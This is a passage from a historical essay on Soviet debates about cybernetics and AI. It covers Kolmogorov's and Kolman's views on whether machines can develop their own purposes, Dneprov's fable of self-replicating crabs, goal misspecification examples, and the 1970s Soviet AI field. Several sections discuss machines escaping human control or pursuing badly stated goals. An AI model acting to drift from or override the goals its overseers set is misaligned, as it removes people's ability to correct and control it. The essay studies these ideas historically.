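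Such a change can happen quickly. Suppose sixteen crabs are left when the metal runs out. Fifteen take only loose metal, and one, through a copying error, also treats other crabs as metal. In each round, every crab of the second kind dismantles one of the first kind and uses the parts to build a copy of itself. After four rounds, all sixteen crabs are of the second kind.

| Round | Crabs that leave others alone | Crabs that dismantle others |
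|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 1 |
| 1 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

After four rounds, every crab hunts other crabs, although nobody programmed the first one to do so. Someone arriving on the island then would naturally say that the crabs want each other's metal.

Cookling did want the crabs to fight, so his mistake was of the kind Wiener described a year and a half later. He wanted a crab that destroys enemy weapons, but conditions on the island favoured any crab that could get hold of metal, whoever owned it. Dneprov gave his inventor an English name and a military employer, so a Soviet reader could blame the disaster on Western arms makers, but the table would be the same if a Soviet engineer had brought the crabs.

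### Goals without a goal-setter

Kolmogorov discussed in "Automata and Life" how purposes come into existence. People often defined cybernetics as the science of control systems, and took it for granted that every such system has a purpose. Kolmogorov thought this was adequate as long as scientists studied only systems that resemble us. A science of living and artificial systems also has to explain where purposes come from, and he saw no other science that cybernetics could ask. He wanted to know how ordinary causes, working in a complex system over a long development, produce something one can describe as acting for a purpose. (The American translators wrote "rationally", but his Russian word means "in a way that suits a purpose".)

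Purpose was a sensitive subject in the Soviet Union. In *О проблеме цели в понимании природы*, an article in the journal of the Estonian Academy of Sciences, M. G. Makarov (1961) called the question of whether goals exist in nature, outside consciousness, one form of the basic question of philosophy, how mind is related to matter. For centuries religious thinkers had explained living things by the ends they serve, a doctrine known as teleology. Makarov counted the fight against teleology among materialism's greatest services to natural science, though he did not consider the doctrine simply an absurd mistake. Berg had also listed the relation between cause and purpose among the philosophical questions that cybernetics raised. Kolmogorov stayed on the materialist side because he treated purpose as a product of causes, not a force that guides them.

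Kolmogorov's example of a borderline case was a crystal. We usually say that something acts purposefully if it protects itself from harm or helps to reproduce its own kind. A seed crystal in a suitable solution grows and repeats its own structure, which looks a little like reproduction, but it has no separate organs. Kolmogorov called it an intermediate form and thought such forms were bound to exist. If so, purposefulness comes in degrees, and nobody had to supply it at a particular moment in the history of life.

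Kolmogorov then turned to heredity. Biologists say that the purpose of the mechanism of inheritance is to recreate a given form while leaving room for variation and progress. He asked who sets this purpose, and who, apart from the system itself, gives a species the aim of developing by eliminating unsuitable specimens and reproducing improved ones. He added that anyone who imitates life with automata must account for the way aims change as a system evolves.

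Kolman did not discuss this argument in detail. He repeated that any power a machine had to improve itself would come from its designer's idea. That is a reasonable description of the machines of the 1960s, but as a general principle it is awkward for a materialist. If purposes can come only from an earlier being with purposes, then human purposes must also have come from one. Kolman had warned that people who call the universe a clock will soon ask for a watchmaker, and his own principle leads to the same question. Like other Soviet Marxists, he believed that people with goals had developed from matter without any, so he had to accept that goals had arisen by themselves at least once.

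He could still have replied that machines are different because they begin with a human purpose and do not evolve. But beginning with a human purpose offers little protection once a thing can copy itself. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits to shoot. By the 1920s the country had billions of them, and they were eating the pastures, which was no part of his purpose. It was true, though, that the machines of 1961 did not evolve.

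In *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (1963), a survey of the Soviet dispute for Czech readers, Tondl noted that Kolmogorov had once been more sceptical of cybernetics. This may explain why Kolmogorov wrote in 1958 that people set the goals but asked in 1961 how systems set their own. The two need not conflict if the 1958 statement describes existing machines and the 1961 question concerns what a science of organised systems must explain. But on that reading, Kolman could not use the 1958 statement as a prediction.

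Kolmogorov's argument makes Wiener's problem worse, because it implies that a machine may stop pursuing a goal even if people stated it correctly. The argument does not imply that machines will want to rule. The goals that a population of copying machines develops depend on which machines get copied. If people choose which ones to copy, as breeders choose dogs, they can favour obedience, but only the kind they know how to test. Kolmogorov did not discuss these consequences and never presented changing aims as a danger.

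### Capitalism and the golem

Many Soviet authors held that the danger came from the society that used the machines. Berg illustrated this with a remark Lenin made in 1920. Russia was desperately short of fuel and had vast peat deposits, but digging peat was close to penal labour. Lenin said that hunger had driven people to such work under capitalism, while a socialist state could not send them to it and would have to bring in machines. Berg expected automation under socialism to improve working conditions and narrow the gap between mental and physical work. Engineers and technicians at automatic production lines would replace workers at lathes, and scientists would run the most complex plants.

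This argument is serious when applied to working conditions. The same digging machine frees a worker who has another job to go to and ruins one who doesn't, so the effect of a machine depends on social arrangements, as Wiener himself thought.

Wiener had predicted that complex automatic equipment would need more educated workers, and that educated people are less willing to submit to someone else's will. He warned that society might therefore fall apart even if the machines did not revolt. Kolman replied that people revolt against automation because capitalism exploits and dehumanises them. In a communist society, he wrote, a person consciously accepts the discipline of the collective, and its will becomes his own.

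Kolman admitted one real danger, the use of cybernetics in a nuclear war with rockets. He recalled Wiener telling him at a congress on cybernetic medicine in Naples, in the autumn of 1964, that the thought tormented him. Kolman must have mistaken the year, because Wiener died in March 1964. He compared Wiener with Einstein, whose formula had unintentionally opened the way to nuclear weapons, and said that Wiener could not destroy the golem he had made. In Kolman's view, Wiener never fully understood that the social system, not science, was to blame when people turned the achievements of genius against humanity.

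This admission weakens Kolman's claim that machines only serve. Machines that obey whoever sets their goals are still dangerous if those people are planning a nuclear war. Kolman also wrote as if the danger existed only on one side, although Soviet officers had written the first open Soviet books on computers. A badly scored war game would mislead the generals of either side and lead to deaths on both.

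Kolman described what a communist society would require of its machines. In his cybernetic model of such a society, no part is idle or overloaded, and feedback corrects every departure from balance. Local branches adapt to local conditions and chance events instead of following a rigid program. Information flows equally well from the "brain" to the "peripheral organs" and back, with as little distortion as possible. The society spends the minimum on producing and distributing goods and guarantees all its members the maximum use of them.

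The two-way flow of information is relevant to Wiener's warning, because reports that came too late bankrupted the owner of the bottle factory. Kolman wanted accurate reports, but he did not say how quickly they would have to arrive or why a factory director whose bonus depended on them would report honestly.

Kolman's last requirement shows how easily one can misstate a goal without noticing. Suppose that planners have three plans. The first costs 100 units and produces 100 units of goods, the second costs 60 and produces 80, and the third costs 20 and produces 20. The third has the minimum cost, the first has the maximum output, and the second produces the most per unit spent. A reader takes Kolman's sentence as a general wish for thrift and plenty, but a machine would have to be told which of the three he meant. The same difficulty would arise under capitalism.

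### Fear as half-knowledge

Kolmogorov attributed the fear of cybernetics to half-knowledge, but the fears he described in his lecture have little to do with control. Some people disliked the idea of being completely explained, and others feared that the explanation would be disappointing. They worried, for example, that if cyberneticists looked for objective signs to tell beings who want serious music from beings who don't, endless analysis would reveal no good reason for ranking this music above any other combination of sounds.

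Kolmogorov's reply about our unlimited possibilities is a good answer to someone who feels that an explanation would belittle him. It does not address the monkey's paw, which is dangerous however people feel about being explained. Wiener's warning cannot be attributed to half-knowledge either, since he founded the subject. Knowing how a machine works relieves some fears but creates others. Someone who learns how Samuel's program chose its moves will stop suspecting it of malice, but he will also learn that nothing outside its formula affects its choices.

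Kolman gave a similar psychological explanation. He wrote that popular accounts of automata tempt some readers and frighten others. The frightened readers cannot accept that machines are intruding on thought, which they regard as the privilege of the "tsar of nature". He thought both groups were getting carried away.

In the lecture, Kolmogorov did mention Stanisław Lem's story "The Friend", which he called interesting and witty and described as a story about a machine that wants to rule humanity. In the story, a timid, lonely man collects electrical parts for a friend whom nobody has seen, and the friend turns out to be an electronic brain. It has no army and depends on people who help it out of fondness or curiosity. The story suits Wiener's comparison with the clever Greek slave better than the monkey's paw does. Kolmogorov cited it as an example of fiction about unfamiliar kinds of minds,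 and went on to make fun of Yefremov's aliens. He did not say whether he thought such a machine was possible, or what people should do about it.

### A machine without a biography

The science fiction writer Sever Gansovsky asked about control more directly than most of the scientists. In an essay in the 1968 collection, he wondered whether machines would become cleverer than people and whether a machine civilisation might replace ours as a natural step in evolution. He also asked whether taking apart an intelligent robot would one day resemble murder, or carrying out the sentence of some scientific court. He concluded that we probably have nothing to fear and that no machine will drive humanity off the Earth.

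Gansovsky's reason was that a machine cannot be a person. Every human personality, he argued, is the result of four biographies. The first is the evolution of the species, which gives a human being his body. The second is his own physical growth, and the third is the culture of his people, which he takes in with its language. The fourth is his own life in society. A machine fed *War and Peace* can list which words follow any given words, but it does not know the novel as a reader does. Natasha Rostova matters to readers because they have had dreams similar to hers. To form a personality, Gansovsky thought, the machine would have to breathe fresh air with pleasure, have a family and friends, and be capable of love and hate.

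This may well be right about novels, but it does not support his conclusion about danger. A machine does not need a personality to do harm, as the golem shows. Gansovsky mentioned that Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, had defined intelligence as the ability to make a suitable choice based on the information received. Gansovsky admitted that, by this definition, machines had already far surpassed people on many narrow problems. Wiener's argument requires only that ability, because a machine that makes excellent choices for a badly stated goal is more dangerous than one that makes poor choices.

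Gansovsky also allowed that a machine unlike man could become a personality, but only in a stable and developed society of its own kind. He thought it quite hypothetical whether people could create such a society independent of themselves. Dneprov's crabs are far from a society, but they are a population that nobody directs, and Kolmogorov had asked whether machines could reproduce and evolve. If machines could, Gansovsky's reassurance would depend on how well people watched them.

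Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky considered the opposite case, in which machines do join society. They would accept an artificial being as fully alive only if it could live from birth to death among natural ones, under the same laws and with equal rights. They described a natural being as one that cries for no clear reason at one, asks wise and foolish questions at three to five, and plans satellites at thirty. They set this standard mainly to show how far engineers were from meeting it. But a being that met it would choose its own goals, as other citizens do. People could restrain it only by law and could no longer treat its independence as a design fault.

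They did expect thinking automata to appear eventually, and to think quite differently from people. An aeroplane does not fly like a bird, and the first locomotives with legs failed. They held that the gap between organisms and machines grows as technology advances. They regarded this as a point about engineering, but it also concerns control, because the less a machine's methods resemble ours, the harder it is to guess from our own experience what it will do when given an order.

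### Keeping the decisions

Glushkov forecast that machines might set each other tasks while people chose the most general ones. This is more realistic than the claim that machines set no tasks at all, and it keeps human control at the top, where there are few enough decisions for people to make.

Mistakes can still enter when a general goal is turned into instructions for a machine. Suppose that people decide to keep every home warm using as little fuel as possible. Somebody has to turn this into a quantity that a machine can measure, and chooses the temperature of the water leaving the boiler house. Keeping that water at 90 degrees takes the least fuel when very little of it is pumped, so the machine pumps very little and the flats are cold. The machine followed its instructions exactly. The mistake was in the choice of quantity, which looked too technical to need a public discussion. The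 heavy chandeliers that Khrushchev complained about had the same cause.

Tondl, like Glushkov, counted the abilities of machines among those of people, and added that every advance in these abilities brings new problems. Counting them this way does not answer the fear of losing control, because it assumes that people will keep control. A machine adds to people's abilities only while they can control it, as a car does only while its driver can steer it.

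Tondl had a better argument, based on levels of programming. He thought machines were superior at the lower levels, where they carry out operations at great speed, but people were still better at the higher ones, such as making programs that make programs. People could also use vague terms and make sensible decisions from incomplete or inaccurate information. This would be a good reason to leave goals to people, since human goals are usually vague. But Tondl did not treat the boundary as fixed, because he thought learning machines were immensely promising.

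He also argued that people cannot supervise everything a complex machine does, because the more elements it has, the more often one fails. If each element lasts 10,000 hours on average, a machine with 1,000 elements has a failure about every ten hours. With ten billion elements, roughly the number of nerve cells in the cortex, it would have about 280 failures a second. No operator could deal with these, so people would have to let the machine detect and correct its own faults long before the question of goals came up.

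The 1968 collection also included an essay by the French writer Albert Ducrocq, who expected people to study the world and assign tasks, and machines to solve them. He pointed out that existing factories have to be adapted to automatic machines. A robot can use only a few kinds of information, so engineers have to simplify its surroundings, and they may change the raw material, the process or even the product to do so. People who believe they are still choosing the product may therefore be choosing only among products that suit the machine.

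Ducrocq built an electronic fox in 1953, with motors and circuits for touch, hearing, sight, a kind of smell and a sense of its own orientation. Every stimulus changed its central circuit, so its behaviour depended on its whole past, and after some time on its own it showed conditioned reflexes. The builders could not have worked out its current state from their original plans, so they put two lamps on its head to signal its internal development in binary code. This is a modest practical answer to Wiener's point about the patient whose muscles send back no signals. A machine running an economy would need more than two lamps to give its supervisors reports they could understand and act on in time.

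Amosov and Glushkov were more convinced that people had never had control than afraid that they would lose it. In his 1968 booklet, Amosov presented models as a way to improve management in medicine, psychology and economics, and Glushkov wanted computers to manage the Soviet economy. On this view, doing without the machines would be dangerous. Neither man entirely ignored the risk of losing control. Amosov's remark that a complex model will alter its original programs as it learns is about as close as any of the scientists came to admitting that a machine's goals might change. He did not explain how people could regulate this. His artificial intellect without emotions would have only the interests that people gave it, which rules out a machine like Lem's but not one like the golem, whose two interests came from the rabbi.

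### Becoming part machine

One way to avoid a conflict between people and machines is to combine them. The last chapter of the 1968 collection includes an essay on living in symbiosis with the robot, and one by Akchurin on the cyborg as the man of the space age. The Americans Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline had coined the word "cyborg" in 1960 for a person with built-in devices that keep the body in balance in space without his having to think about it, leaving him free to explore. Such a device is part of the person and does not act independently, so it has no opportunity to develop other aims. Glushkov's idea of information immortality went much further, since a recorded person would exist entirely in a machine and keep his own goals.

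Combining human and machine means the machine is no longer a rival, but its orders can still be badly stated. A device that holds an astronaut's blood pressure at the right level for rest will also hold it there when he has to run, and he may faint. Unlike the owner of the bottle factory, though, the astronaut will feel within seconds that something is wrong.

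## How "artificial intelligence" became a Soviet research field in the 1970s

While other authors argued about whether machines might escape control, a group at the Academy of Sciences defined a new field in terms of control. They called it "artificial intelligence", a name coined in the United States in the 1950s, although their leader denied that a machine had any intelligence of its own. They used the name for a set of tools for managing systems too complicated for formulas, such as a seaport or the national economy.

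Soviet scientists did this kind of research long before they called it artificial intelligence. In a survey, the CIA (1964) found it under the heading of cybernetics and included pattern recognition, machine learning, planning and brain modelling. The agency judged the Soviet work about as advanced as the American. Twenty years later, the people in charge of Soviet artificial intelligence defined the field more narrowly and thought they were far behind.

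### Two committees and a conference

Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control who wanted to apply cybernetics to the economy, did more than anyone to get the name "artificial intelligence" accepted. (Dmitry Pospelov, whose recollections of the 1950s campaign appear above, only shared his surname.) Kirtchik has traced Germogen's lobbying in the Academy's archives. In 1973 the Academy created a Scientific Council on Artificial Intelligence within its Committee on Systems Analysis, and in 1974 it added a section on the subject to Berg's cybernetics council. Germogen headed both. Their membership overlapped a good deal, and included Glushkov, the programmer Andrei Yershov and the aerospace engineer Dmitry Okhotsimsky.

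Researchers at many institutes could now plan projects and apply for funding under one name. The section ran an open seminar in Moscow for many years. It also made possible the first Soviet congress devoted entirely to artificial intelligence, held in Tbilisi in 1974.

The Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence took place in the same city in September 1975. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired its international committee, which included Berg and the Americans Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. The conference drew 220 foreign scientists, more than a hundred of them from the United States. Amosov's group showed its film of the robot cart there.

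Soviet and American researchers had different ideas of a good paper. A Soviet participant complained in his report that the American contributions were "very specific, utilitarian" and lacked theoretical justification, though he admitted they were effective. Soviet specialists came away believing that their theory was as good as anyone's, and in some areas better. They also saw that they were behind in funding, training, equipment and applications, and in how quickly researchers heard about each other's work.

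Contacts grew for a few years. In 1977 a Soviet group spent two weeks visiting American universities and companies, including Stanford, IBM and Xerox, and a joint working group looked at the use of computers in economics and management. The same year Germogen and the British researcher Donald Michie organised an international meeting at Repino, near Leningrad. Cooperation then slowed with the repression of the human rights movement, the invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

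The field stayed small. In 1975 the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 people capable of leading a project in artificial intelligence. In 1986 Germogen estimated that about 250 people worked in the field, while the United States probably had several thousand. The two Soviet figures don't measure growth, because the first counts only potential project leaders and the second counts everyone. Soviet researchers still had no journal, research centre or university department of their own.

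After Germogen's 1986 report, the Academy's presidium decided to take the section out of cybernetics and make it a separate Council on Artificial Intelligence. The council started in 1987 and answered to the division for computer science. The Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence followed in 1989, with Dmitry Pospelov as president.

### Control without a full description

Dmitry's ideas dominated the field in the 1970s and early 1980s. They came partly from a winter school that met every year from 1961 to 1970 at Komarovo, another resort near Leningrad. The mathematicians, engineers and biologists who attended came to agree that nobody can describe a "large" system completely enough to control it from one centre, because it may be too complex or uncertain, or require too much calculation.

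The mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin had found a way for very simple devices to act sensibly without any description of their surroundings. One of his automata chooses between two actions and wins or loses after each choice. It has a set number of memory levels for each action. Each win moves it one level deeper in its current action, until it reaches the bottom. Each loss moves it one level back up, and if it loses at the top level, it switches to the other action.

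Suppose A wins 60 per cent of the time and B wins 40 per cent. An automaton with only one level switches after every loss, and in the long run it spends 60 per cent of its time on A. With five levels it spends 88 per cent there, and with ten levels 98 per cent. Adding levels makes the automaton less likely to leave the action that usually wins, though it never estimates the odds.

Tsetlin also studied games between many such automata, each reacting only to its own wins and losses. He and his colleagues believed that local coordination worked better than central command for getting the members of a system to pursue a common goal. Kirtchik points out that applying this idea to the management of organisations contradicted the official ideology of a state run from the top. The idea was also hard to reconcile with Glushkov's single system for the whole economy, though Glushkov belonged to the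 same committees. In 1984 Dmitry Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky, who had worked with Tsetlin, published a popular book on decentralised control called *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*.

An automaton like Tsetlin's learns from its mistakes, and a port cannot tolerate a few hundred mistakes while the automaton learns. The port's dispatchers already know a great deal about it, but their knowledge is hard to use because it is in words or not explicit at all.

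### The maze

The psychologist Veniamin Pushkin had studied how railway dispatchers think, and from 1964 to 1970 he and Dmitry ran a seminar on the psychology of thinking at the Moscow Energy Institute. In *Rules of creative thinking*, Babintseva describes how Pushkin's experiments turned him against the Logic Theory Machine, a theorem-proving program by the Americans Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He claimed the program did not capture how people think creatively.

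He and Dmitry made the same complaint about Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver. Given a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted operations, the program searches for a sequence of operations that reaches the goal. They called this the "maze model", because at every fork the program picks one of the corridors that somebody has already built. People solving real problems are seldom given a list of options.

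In an invented example, an express is catching up with a goods train on a single-track line, and the program's list of options includes holding either train at the next station. The dispatcher remembers that a factory has a siding two kilometres ahead and sends the goods train into it. If the siding isn't on the list, the program will not find this solution however long it searches.

In *Thinking and Automata* (1972), Pushkin and Dmitry proposed a machine that would store a model of its surroundings and build the maze for itself. They called it a giromat, a word from a novel by Lem. In 1969, Dmitry had written that a machine could become better at creative problems only if it contained a "semiotic system", or system of signs, for the world outside it.

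This shifts the difficulty to the choice of vocabulary, since a giromat whose language has no word for sidings will also miss the siding. But the shift is worthwhile, because a small vocabulary can describe many situations. Ten objects and five relations that can hold between any two of them, such as "stands behind", give 450 simple statements, and any consistent set of these statements describes a possible state of the railway. Nobody could list that many corridors in advance.

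### Running a port in words

Dmitry called his method situational management, and he set it out most fully in a book of that name in 1986. He intended it for systems such as a seaport, a large company or a city. Each of these is more or less unique, so there is no general theory of it. Nobody can state its purpose exactly enough to optimise it, and it contains people, who have wills of their own. His procedure runs roughly as follows:

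1. Describe the present situation in a restricted language, with a fixed stock of objects, properties and relations.
2. Check whether the situation calls for any action.
3. If it does, find the class it belongs to. The classes come from experienced people, and group the situations in which they would decide alike.
4. Take the decision attached to that class.
5. If several decisions fit, work out on a model what each would lead to, and compare the results.

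The seaport is his example of a large system, but the details here are invented. If the port has ten berths, and each can be in 20 states, from empty to any stage of loading, the whole port has 20¹⁰ states, or about ten trillion. No one could write a table with a decision for each of them, so the programmers write down some decisions that a good dispatcher made about arriving ships.

| Cargo | Berth | Railway wagons | Dispatcher's decision |
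|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | free | close | unload into the wagons |
| fish | free | very close | unload into the wagons |
| fish | free | very far | unload into the cold store |
| timber | free | very far | unload onto the quay |
| timber | taken | close | wait at anchor |

The program compares the situations that led to the same decision. The first two differ in cargo and in the distance of the wagons. If the program has stored the fact that fruit and fish are perishable, it can form the class "perishable cargo, free berth, wagons close or very close". A ship then arrives with meat, and the wagons are very close. The table has no such case, but meat is perishable, so the program puts the ship in this class and selects unloading into the wagons.

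If the wagons are neither far nor close, the ship falls between two classes, and the program has to compare the consequences. For example, if the wagons could reach the berth within an hour and the cold store is nearly full, that would be enough to choose between the classes.

The method fails when the language lacks a necessary word. If the wagons beside the berth have no refrigeration in July, but the language has no word for refrigeration, the description and the advice are the same as before and the meat spoils. Wiener's war games had this fault when the scoring left out the cities. Such an omission is easier to find in a restricted language than in a list of numerical weights, because a dispatcher can read the description and say at once what is missing.

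Words such as "close" need their own rules, which Dmitry called pseudo-physical logics because they represent how people ordinarily think about space, time and causes, not how physicists do. His scale for distance runs from "very far" through "neither far nor close" to "very close". The right word depends on the case, since 300 metres is far for a man carrying a crate but very close for a train. If the wagons are very close to a shed and the shed is very close to the berth, one can say that the wagons are close to the berth. But a program that concluded "very close" each time could go from one railway sleeper to the next and prove that Moscow is very close to Leningrad, so the word has to weaken as the chain grows.

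Dmitry worked on this in dialogue with the American Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. *Fuzzy Situational Inference for Expert Systems with Fuzzy Logic* (Melikhov, Bershtein and Korovin, 1992) built a similar method on Zadeh's ideas. It compares a fuzzy description of the present state with a set of standard situations and infers the decision from the match. Wagons might count as "close" to degree 0.7 and "far" to degree 0.3, so one borderline word no longer excludes a ship from every class.

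It is hard to judge how well all this worked in practice. Kirtchik mentions some applications, or at least experiments, in management, industry and medical diagnosis, but finds the Soviet programme far more speculative than the American one. The programme has had successors, such as Fridman's *Опыт интеллектуализации методов ситуационного моделирования* (2022), which applies artificial intelligence to the situational modelling and control of spatial systems and builds the preferences of the person in charge into the comparison of scenarios.

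### Two chess programs

According to Kirtchik, members of the Academy's programme often said that programs that played chess or composed music belonged to operations research, the mathematics of finding the best plan. They had in mind Kaissa, the chess program that Mikhail Donskoy's group developed at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. Kaissa won the first world championship for chess programs in Stockholm in 1974, so the leaders of Soviet artificial intelligence were excluding the country's best-known success from their field.

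Kaissa chose a move by working through possible moves and replies and scoring the resulting positions. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, leads to about 1.5 million final positions. Many of these don't need to be scored. If White already has a move that keeps the game level and then finds that another move lets Black win a rook, White can reject that second move without examining Black's other replies. A program that skips such replies and looks at the best moves first can reach the same choice after scoring about 2,450 positions.

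This is fast and exact, but no chess player thinks that way, so the leaders of the field regarded Kaissa as a piece of combinatorial mathematics.

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and electrical engineer, was trying to make a machine play chess like a master. In 1968 he published an algorithm that treats a master's play as a control system with three levels. The lowest level is a single piece with a target and a path to it. The middle level is a local fight, made up of that piece and all the pieces on both sides that can help or hinder it. The top level is the whole board, seen as a set of these fights.

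The program would consider only moves that belonged to one of the fights. If four moves out of 35 qualified, it could look eight moves ahead by examining about 65,000 final positions instead of more than two trillion. The hard part was identifying those four moves. Botvinnik had government support and a group of mathematicians, and he worked on his program, Pioneer, until a few years before his death in 1995. It never became a competitive player, but in 1979 he proposed using its model to plan repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy over 15 and 25 years.

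Kaissa won but did not count as artificial intelligence, while Botvinnik's program, which never worked properly, came much closer to what the field's leaders wanted. This is perverse by Kolmogorov's criterion, which judges a system by what it does. But the leaders needed methods for ports and factories, where nobody has a complete list of legal moves or an agreed score, and Kaissa's method depends on having both. Botvinnik's way of reducing a large problem to a few local ones might carry over, as he himself thought.

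### What the statisticians had found

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked at the same institute as Donskoy, as did Mark Aizerman's rival machine learning group. None of them belonged to the Academy's bodies for artificial intelligence or took part in the international congresses on the subject held in the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when one can trust a rule that a program has learned from examples. The program searches a family of rules for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples, but that rule may do well on them by luck and badly on everything else. Their answer depends on how many different ways the rules in the family can sort the examples into "yes" and "no".

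Rules of the form "stop the process if the temperature is above *t*", where *t* can be any value, can sort 20 different temperatures into two groups in only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible ways. This is because the result depends only on where *t* falls among the temperatures. If one of these rules fits the examples, that is some evidence that it is right. A family of rules that could produce all 1,048,576 groupings would always include one that fit the examples perfectly, whatever the answers were, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the rule was right.

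In work published between 1968 and 1971 they turned this into a guarantee. If *n* examples come independently from the same source as future cases, then

P(for some rule in the family, the error rate on the examples differs from the true one by more than ε) ≤ 4 *m*(2*n*) e^(−ε²*n*/8),

where *m*(2*n*) is the largest number of ways the family can sort 2*n* examples. For the temperature rules, *m*(2*n*) is 2*n* + 1. With 20,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about two in a million. The formula is very cautious, and far fewer examples are usually enough. For a family that can sort anything in every way, *m*(2*n*) is 2²ⁿ, the right-hand side is greater than 1, and there is no guarantee. This also makes precise what was wrong with Amosov's models, in which a specialist could redraw hundreds of curves until everything fitted.

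In 1964 the CIA thought it "highly probable" that Soviet work on artificial intelligence would produce significant theoretical achievements within five years. It was right, but the achievements came in work that the field's Soviet leaders would soon not count as artificial intelligence. Vapnik moved to the United States around 1990 and helped develop one of the most widely used learning methods of the following decade.

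Kirtchik attributes the exclusion to the need to mark out a separate field. If artificial intelligence meant handling problems that people can describe in words but not in formulas, then learning from measurements was a different subject. Such work already went under the names "adaptive systems" and "bionics", which had their own section in the cybernetics council, so its practitioners may not have missed the new label much. The separation was still present in 1998, when Dmitry Pospelov divided computer science into 14 areas in an essay for his collection with Fet. He listed statistical pattern recognition separately from artificial intelligence, although by then he counted learning as part of artificial intelligence.

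Another argument for the boundary was practical. A manager has to answer for his decisions, and a description in words gives him reasons he can check and repeat to his superiors. A rule learned from 20,000 measurements may be more reliable without giving him such reasons.

### "In the literal sense"

Soviet scientists continued to debate Turing's question of whether machines can think after the field had committees. The CIA reported that about a thousand specialists had discussed it in Moscow in June 1962, at a conference on the philosophical problems of cybernetics. The physiologist Pyotr Anokhin argued there that a machine could solve only problems set by people, using methods people had given it. Glushkov and Alexander Feldbaum, a specialist in automation, answered that some machines already set themselves smaller problems in order to solve a large one. The CIA's analysts thought that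 Kolmogorov's view was gaining support.

Germogen Pospelov, who headed the field by the 1980s, told the Academy in 1986 that there was no artificial intelligence "in the literal sense" and never would be. In the same report he asked for a council to develop the field. He had written in a 1985 book that computers can produce the same results as human creative work because people have put their knowledge into them. The machine has no intellect of its own, he argued, and a chess tournament between computers is really one between programmers.

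This is the old objection that a machine contains only what people put into it. Samuel's draughts program remains the obvious problem for it, because the program beat Samuel, who had written it himself.

Dmitry made a more careful claim in 1976, when he told *Literaturnaya gazeta*, the newspaper that had mocked American thinking machines in 1950, that no existing program could imitate natural intelligence and that it does not reduce to logic or calculation. The claim about programs was surely true in 1976, and it left open what later ones might do. His own work suggests why he was cautious. He thought a machine would need a store of human culture to cope with human situations, and he took typical characters and plots from Vladimir Propp's analysis of fairy tales and Mikhail Bakhtin's account of Italian masks.

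### Metaphors or shared assumptions

Historians disagree about why the leaders of Soviet artificial intelligence saw the computer as a tool. Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet cybernetics, wrote his 1991 Moscow dissertation on research programmes in artificial intelligence. In a 2011 article, which Kirtchik summarises and disputes, he traced the difference between American and Soviet research to metaphors. He argued that Americans prized freedom of choice and so pictured thinking as choosing between options, as in a maze. Russian culture, he argued, had little respect for freedom of choice but prized creativity, so Soviet researchers pictured thinking as making something new. *Love-Hate for Man-Machine Metaphors in Soviet Physiology* (Gerovitch 2003) had already examined the influence of metaphors on science.

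The explanation fits Pushkin's attack on the maze very well but fits Kaissa badly, since Soviet mathematicians wrote that program and it only chose between options, as Tsetlin's automata do. Meanwhile, Americans were criticizing the maze too. In 1968 the computer scientist Saul Amarel showed how much easier a puzzle becomes when described differently, which is close to Dmitry's point, and in 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a book attacking the assumptions of artificial intelligence research.

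Kirtchik objects that when Soviet authors praised creativity, they were contrasting it with mechanical activity, not with freedom of choice. She traces the tool view partly to the widespread Soviet belief that thought comes from social life. Ilyenkov held this belief, as did Yury Lotman, the leading figure of the Tartu–Moscow school of semiotics, who wrote in 1977 that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from culture, the collective mind, not the individual one. She also points to how central control theory was to the field. In a conference abstract, Kirtchik (2025) repeats that the aim was to model and control behaviour, and places Dmitry's work at the point where controlling machines turns into managing societies.

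Her account covers more of the evidence, but the assumption about social thought was less widely shared than she suggests. Rezaev and Tregubova (2024), in *Философия общения и искусственный интеллект*, compare Soviet and Western debates since the 1960s. They discuss, among others, David Dubrovsky, who argued against Ilyenkov that the mind is a function of the individual brain. Amosov, whose group belonged to the same research community, forecast in 1974 that models would surpass human intelligence. The research itself also relied little on the assumption. Pushkin studied the thinking of individual dispatchers, and Botvinnik, a chess master, studied his own.

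The tool view also suited its supporters. Germogen was asking for money to improve the management of the economy, and a tool for managers was much easier to defend before the presidium than a rival to them. In the 1980s he ran Granite, a project to link the separate management systems of Soviet industry into one network that planners could consult through descriptions in words. Berg had similarly written in 1961 that people would keep ultimate control of automated systems, and Babintseva shows how the state came to want more creative workers in those years to build and run its automatic machinery.

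The timing of the next change supports this. Kirtchik dates the move from "control systems" to "intelligent systems", a kind of general information technology, to the years after 1987, when the field had left cybernetics and the idea of the market was replacing that of the plan. Beliefs about the social origin of thought would hardly have changed so quickly, but the prospect of managing a planned economy disappeared within a few years. Dmitry's 1998 list puts knowledge, inference, learning and expert systems under artificial intelligence, and control under another heading.
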